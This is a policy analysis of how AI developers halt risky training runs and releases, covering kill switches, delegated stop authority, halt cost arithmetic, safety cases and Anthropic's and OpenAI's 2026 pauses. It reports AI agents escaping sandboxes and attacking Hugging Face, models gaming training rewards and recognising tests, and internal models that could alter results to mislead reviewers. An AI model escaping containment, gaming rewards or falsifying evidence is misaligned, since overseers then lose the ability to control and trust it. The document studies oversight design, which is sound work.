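OpenAI's kill switch stops the model, but the rest of the job can keep running, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The switch also cannot undo what the model has already done. If an agent has copied a program to another company's server, that program can continue after the agent stops.

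Control Room would have helped in September, because a working automatic stop could have ended the run minutes after the alert. But if the software had again left the decision to staff, and they had again hesitated for two and a half hours, Control Room would have made almost no difference. It shortens only what happens after the alert, its acknowledgement and the hesitation, which together took up to 168 minutes.

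A researcher may also be able to stop a job but not know whether she is allowed to. She might hesitate to halt the company's largest run if it belongs to another team, or if her manager would blame her for a false alarm. The company also has to decide who can lift a stop, and whether the stopped team can request a new ID for the same work. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many false alerts have led to a stop.

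### A delegation that staff could use

The invented developer could settle these points on a single page.

| Element | Rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | A critical alert that nobody has shown to be false within 30 minutes, or an intrusion score of 50 or more while safeguards stop less than 95% of misuse attempts |
| Holder and deputy | The chief risk officer, or a named deputy on call. Either can act alone |
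| Default action | For an alert, software stops the run unless the holder signs a reason to continue. For a high score, the holder stops the run or delays the release. New jobs cannot use the same checkpoint |
| Maximum duration | Five days, after which the board's risk committee must vote. Without a vote, the halt lasts until the next board meeting |
| Notice to the board | Within 24 hours, to the risk committee, with the signal, its date and what has stopped |
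| Restart | A written explanation of the cause, a repeat of the test that raised the alarm, and signatures from the holder and the executive responsible for the run. If they disagree, the committee decides |

The deputy is essential because September 20 was a Sunday, and the July attack also ran over a weekend. The default matters even more, because a holder who is unsure will probably wait to sign. Requiring a signature to continue, rather than to halt, means that uncertainty leads to a halt.

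Campos and colleagues would keep the chief risk officer out of such decisions. Letting the officer order a temporary stop is a reasonable exception, because the officer still could not approve a release or restart a run alone. A developer that wants a stricter separation could give that power to an executive with no responsibility for launches.

The duration rule has to keep managers from ending a halt by blocking a committee meeting, which they could do if halts expired after five days even without a vote by the directors. It also has to keep the holder from shutting down a project alone, which could happen if halts never expired. Under the rule in the table, the directors can end a halt on any day by meeting, which a small committee can do by telephone.

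### What stock exchanges do

US stock exchanges have used a similar arrangement for decades. Under current rules, all trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. The rules fix the signal, the action and the duration in advance, so nobody has to find the courage to act. The 7% rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed on schedule each time.

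An AI developer can copy an exchange's automatic stop but not its automatic restart, because a 15-minute pause gives traders time to think but doesn't make a dangerous model any safer. An exchange also has an exact index value every second, while an intrusion score takes up to 40 hours to produce and can be several points off. It therefore makes sense to let software act on critical alerts and have a person decide what to do about a high score.

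A badly designed trading halt can make a sell-off worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes when the main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The two thresholds were so close that once trading resumed after the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

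If staff at an AI developer expect the next test to halt a release, they may similarly try to launch before the result arrives. The invented developer should therefore also bar any release while a required test is under way.

### Is it better to halt or to wait?

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real and the board meets in 45 days. Staff need five days to establish that an alarm is false, so a halt lasts five days in that case. If the alarm is real, the halt lasts until the board meets. The expected length of the halt is:

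0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 45 = 7.0 idle days

If the developer instead lets the run continue until the board meets, the expected harm is:

0.05 × 45 = 2.25 days of real harm

Halting is better than waiting when 2.25 days of harm cost more than seven idle days, which means a day of real harm must cost more than about 3.1 idle days. If an idle day costs $10 million, the developer should halt when a day of real harm would cost more than about $31 million.

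Someone with standing authority to stop the run can also let it continue during the five-day investigation and stop it only if the alarm proves real.

| Choice | Expected idle days | Expected days of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the board | 0 | 2.25 |
| Investigate for five days, then halt if the alarm is real | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Halt at once | 7.0 | 0 |

Investigating first is better than waiting for the board if a day of harm costs more than one idle day. Halting at once is better than investigating first only if a day of harm costs more than 20 idle days, because it adds five idle days to prevent a quarter of a day of harm. If an idle day costs $10 million and a day of harm costs $100 million, the expected cost is $225 million for waiting, $45 million for investigating first and $70 million for halting at once. If a day of harm costs $500 million instead, halting at once is the cheapest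 option.

The calculation assumes that harm builds up evenly, which is often wrong. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a five-day investigation would have ended too late to stop it. The developer should stop first and investigate afterwards if an escape or attack is in progress. Investigating first is usually reasonable if the concern is a rising test score on a model that nobody outside the research team can use.

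The numbers also depend on dollar values that nobody knows well. Engineers can estimate the cost of an idle day from computer rental and salaries, but the harm from a stolen model or a cyberattack could vary by a factor of a thousand. The board should discuss these values before an alarm, when no launch depends on the answer.

### False halts

If only 5% of alarms are real, the developer will halt for 19 false alarms for every real one. With one alarm a month, false alarms would cause about 57 idle days a year, which few companies would tolerate for long. Staff would soon look for reasons to dismiss alarms.

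The best remedy is to clear false alarms faster. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, F is the number of days needed to clear a false one, and T is the number of days until the board meets, halting at once beats waiting when a day of harm costs more than this many idle days:

1 + (1 − p) × F / (p × T)

| Chance that the alarm is real | Break-even if clearing a false alarm takes five days | Break-even if it takes one day |
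|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.0 idle days | 3.2 idle days |
| 5% | 3.1 idle days | 1.4 idle days |
| 20% | 1.4 idle days | 1.1 idle days |

At one alarm a month, clearing each false alarm in one day would reduce idle time from 57 days a year to about 11. A second monitor that rechecks each alert would also raise the chance that an alarm is real.

A narrow halt disrupts less work than a broad one. Control Room can stop a single job, and the developer can then use those computers for other jobs. OpenAI's broad halts in July and September were easier to justify because in both cases the weakness was in systems that many runs shared. Stopping one run would have left the others able to escape the same way.

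### Pressure on the person with the switch

Someone who uses their authority to halt a run causes a certain and visible loss to prevent a harm that probably would not have happened. OpenAI says its September pause hurt it competitively, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is unproven, and the company's pauses are evidence against its strongest form. But even without an explicit order, an employee would know that halting a launch will be unpopular.

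Directors should judge each halt by whether it was reasonable given what the holder knew at the time. If they judge it by its outcome, a holder who follows the rule perfectly will look wrong 19 times out of 20. The holder's pay should not depend on launch dates, and executives should need the board's consent to dismiss the holder. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is a co-founder, which probably makes him hard to overrule but may also give him a large financial interest in the company's success.

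Outsiders could check whether the power to stop a run works in practice. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations deep access to its internal systems, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. METR could compare the lists of critical alerts and halts, and ask why any run continued after an alert.

### Does the board lose control?

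If the board has not delegated authority to stop a release or training run, whoever is on shift makes the decision, or nobody does. Delegating it lets an employee make a decision that could cost tens of millions of dollars without the board, which may worry some directors. But the board writes the rule, can end any halt and can replace the holder. It also keeps the decisions that are hardest to reverse, because the holder can delay a release but cannot approve one.

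Stopping is not always the safe choice, though. If a hospital relies on a model that is already public, switching it off may do more harm than leaving a minor fault in place for a day. The same is true of the models a developer uses to monitor its other models. In such cases, the default should be to roll back to an earlier version or switch to a backup.

A board could also become complacent once someone else has the power to stop a release or training run. A list of halts would not show that this person never uses the power, so at each meeting the directors should also review the alarms after which the person let work continue.

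## Should training and releases be slowed instead?

A developer can keep a risk figure from going out of date by pausing training or release until the results from the last stage are in. It can plan a pause after every stage or halt only in an emergency, after an alarm.

If the hypothetical developer paused its 60-day post-training run three times, each time for a two-week round of intrusion tests, the run would take 102 days. But each score would apply to the exact model that was about to resume training.

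### Safety cases for a training run

OpenAI's guidelines of September 28, 2026 call for a safety case before frontier reinforcement learning continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning.

OpenAI wants the argument to cover three things:

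- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents check the training data for tasks that reward cheating. They also track how often the model recognises tests, and set a level that blocks the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.
- **Containment.** Engineers use checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and the systems around them, then repair the gaps.
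- **Monitoring.** Monitors catch the known kinds of misbehaviour, and the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI wants to immediately put into effect a plan for pausing every affected run.

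Giving each reviewer a veto makes a gate much stricter. If each of three reviewers independently had a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one would spot it 87.5% of the time. But if each also wrongly blocked a sound case 10% of the time, 27% of sound cases would fail. Real reviewers are not independent, since they work for the same company and read the same document, though the dissent report helps by giving them a second one.

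The three parts of the argument can also fail together. On September 20, OpenAI's containment and its automatic shutdown failed in the same incident. A safety case that gave each failure a 1% probability and multiplied the two would have put the chance of both failing at 0.01%.

### Reviews between stages

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes the rest of a model's path to release. The company first trains and tests the model in research without live internet access, then gives it to employees for practical work, and finally releases it to the public. The model needs a safety review before each new stage. At first, OpenAI is less certain of the model's alignment, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains more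 access. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

The review before internal use may be the more important of the two. Developers increasingly use internal models to build and monitor the next ones, and Transformer points out that such a model could alter numbers or hide inconvenient results. That would corrupt the evidence for later reviews. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's suggestion that research is unlikely to slow but companies can withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not address this risk, and it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a test inside OpenAI.

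Months before that attack, two employees warned OpenAI executives that the company was not properly monitoring new models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report based partly on messages its reporters saw. A compulsory review would have forced somebody to answer the warning in writing, but it might not have changed the answer, because OpenAI's November post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

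### GPT-6 Astra in August 2026

OpenAI's Astra model shows what a wait of several weeks can achieve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, even if the company does not plan to release it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did or concluded |
|---|---|
| August 7 | Could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and paused internal work with it that did not meet new security requirements |
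| August 18 | Reported that some Astra training and tests met the new standards, while a significant number of jobs remained paused |
| September 1 | Concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, and that its safeguards were sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Began a limited rollout |

Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026) reports that the August 7 assessment was based on several days of preliminary tests and the views of outside experts. Over the next 25 days, that suspicion became a finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

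The company used the same weeks to move Astra into isolated environments and monitor all its work with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security caused significant costs and delays to frontier research. Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but give only a limited group of testers its strongest cyber functions.

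The wait revealed much more about Astra's capabilities than about how well its safeguards would hold. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient and deferred the details of its testing to the system card at launch, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*. Outsiders therefore could not examine the evidence before the rollout, apart from invited testers such as the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI also released Astra while it was still uncertain how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning.

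Senator Bernie Sanders thought OpenAI should have stopped altogether. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding a pause, and he reminded OpenAI of its 2025 promise to "halt further development" at the Critical level until strong safeguards were in place. thezvi reprints the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. OpenAI's partial pause is compatible with that promise if the safeguards around the remaining work were already strong enough, but outsiders could not check whether they were.

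### What did Anthropic delay?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown severe misalignment. He proposed embedding independent evaluators in each company, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually seeking agreements with authoritarian governments. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he wanted companies to spend the extra time on alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and better day-to-day operations.

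On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced Anthropic's own measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Press accounts of the essay differed. The Associated Press reported a delay in training (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, WPXI), while CNN's Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in general releases (*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

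The two headlines described different parts of the same announcement. The six-week delay applies to training. Amodei said Anthropic had "delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks", and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the essay as saying pretraining moved "from November to January". The separate hold on general releases lasts until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

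Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

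These are useful things to do with six weeks, but they are mostly efforts rather than results. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell whether the work is finished. Anthropic had already told investors in an October 26 filing that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real, but outsiders still can't judge whether January is late enough.

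Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its effect on capability is modest, since six weeks is about a third of the 122-day doubling time. Delaying pre-training also does not by itself stop Anthropic from improving its existing models through post-training.

### A wait before a new model helps to build the next

Amodei also wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help develop more capable successors. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants US law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*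 (2026).

Staff can go on using the previous model during this period, so research doesn't stop and the period isn't a minimum gap between releases. Suppose building the next generation takes 120 days with the new model's help, and work goes half as fast with the old one. The last column of the table shows the longest possible chain of models in a year, where each model helps build the next, however fast the work becomes.

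| Wait | Days to build the next generation | Longest chain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | No limit |
| 14 days | 127 | 26 models |
| 60 days | 150 | 6 models |
| 90 days | 165 | 4 models |

At today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would barely slow a developer. If AI cut the work to ten days, the same wait would extend it to 17. The rule therefore slows a developer most when self-improvement is fastest, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

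Policy analyst Samuel Hammond makes the strongest argument for such a rule, in comments that thezvi quotes. He argues that the slow pace of human work used to leave gaps between models, when researchers probed new capabilities and designed better tests. If AI removes those gaps, someone has to restore them deliberately.

The length of the wait also decides which evidence can arrive in time.

| Evidence | Time needed | Ready within 14 days? | Within 60 days? | Within 90 days? |
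|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented developer's full intrusion test, with improved tools | About two weeks | Barely | Yes | Yes |
| METR's deeper review of Anthropic's August report | 83 days | No | No | Yes |
| Apollo Research's assessment inside OpenAI | Four months | No | No | No |
| The biology trial by Hong and colleagues | 237 days | No | No | No |

The Apollo figure comes from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and covers a team of six. Even 90 days would be too short to gather the slowest evidence, and 14 days is enough only for tests that can be mostly automated.

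A developer could also weaken the rule through its definitions. If the wait applies only to a model that is significantly more capable than the last one, a series of small improvements might never trigger it. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Some work, such as improving training data, can serve both purposes.

### The case against slowing down

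The most common objection to slowing down is that competitors won't wait. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was preparing its delay. A company that waits alone makes only its own models safer, and may lose the lead to a developer that takes fewer precautions.

A law would apply to all US companies, but not to Chinese ones. Amodei says US models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In the example above, a 90-day wait adds 45 days to each generation. If Chinese developers kept building a generation every 120 days, a six-month US lead would disappear after four US generations, or about 22 months.

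President Trump rejected a slowdown on these grounds in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also reports that China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, which makes the international agreement Amodei hopes for seem far off. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposes a slowdown too. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September 2026, and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

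Amodei partly agrees with them. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that the US has enough of a lead to take precautions and has other ways to restrain China. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does. Amodei also disagrees with Zuckerberg, saying that voluntary standards fail if even one developer ignores them. AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further, arguing that a company should stop even if it has to do so alone, because this makes it easier for others to follow. thezvi finds that more plausible than he used to but does not yet accept it.

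Delay also withholds benefits, including from people defending against AI. A hospital is better off if its own staff find an unknown flaw in its network before a criminal does. Sam Altman made a related point about Astra in August, when he said it was not a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few". This is a good argument against keeping a model from everyone, but a weaker one against giving it to defenders first, as Anthropic did with its Mythos-class models. Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult, though, and a small clinic may not get the early access that a large bank probably will.

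Testing a model before anyone uses it also has limits, as OpenAI found when its staff began using the long-running model. A developer that waited for complete evidence before allowing any use might never get it. It makes more sense to allow limited use, such as by 50 monitored employees for a month, and to treat the result as evidence for the next review.

Others distrust the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. Startup founder Brivael Le Pogam worries instead that the state would hold a kill switch over AI and that nobody would restrain the officials in charge of it. He also expects rules for frontier developers to favour the incumbents that help write them. Amodei answers the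 first objection by saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. Le Pogam's objection is harder to answer, although a narrow power to delay a model is less dangerous than a general power over the industry.

Much of the disagreement stems from how fast people expect AI to improve. Policy analyst Dean Ball, who signed an open letter in favour of preparing to control the pace of frontier AI development, said he meant a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. If capabilities keep doubling every four months, good preparation and wide safety margins can compensate for much of the testing delay, and the benefits of long waits are small relative to their drawbacks. If AI shortens the doubling time to weeks, no test that involves people will finish in time unless somebody holds the model back.

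### A fixed wait or a gate?

A fixed wait can end before a model's tests are finished, whereas a gate holds the release until the evidence is complete. The difference matters most when testing takes longer than planned. Suppose half of a developer's models take 20 days to test and the other half take 50. A gate would delay releases by 35 days on average. A fixed wait of 35 days would cause the same average delay, but half the models would be released before their tests were finished. The fixed wait would have to last 50 days for every model to be fully tested before release.

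| What happens | Fixed wait of 35 days | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finish on day 20 | Release on day 35 | Release on day 20 |
| Tests finish on day 50 | Release on day 35, with results missing | Release on day 50 |
| Tests give no clear answer | Release on day 35 | No release, unless someone changes the standard |
| Managers rush the tests to finish on day 10 | Release on day 35, with 25 days for others to find mistakes | Release on day 10 |

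A gate that holds a release until testing is complete is better than a fixed wait when the tests need more time than expected. It is worse when managers decide what counts as complete, because they can shorten the tests to meet a launch date, as some OpenAI testers said had happened with o3. Outsiders can check whether a company observed a fixed wait, but they need access to the company to judge a safety case. thezvi prefers mandatory safety cases to several other ways of pacing AI but concedes they are harder to implement. He also thinks a determined company could probably game any requirements a regulator wrote for risk reports.

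Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable, and would also impose the 60-to-90-day wait. But if the wait ends unless an agency extends it, an overworked agency would let a model through by doing nothing. A safer rule would let a new model start helping with research only after the minimum wait had passed and the required results were in.

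The agency would then need enough staff to finish on time, since a slow evaluator could hold up a harmless model for months. A test that cannot produce a clear result needs a fallback agreed in advance. For a biology trial that takes most of a year, the fallback could be to release the model with precautionary safeguards.
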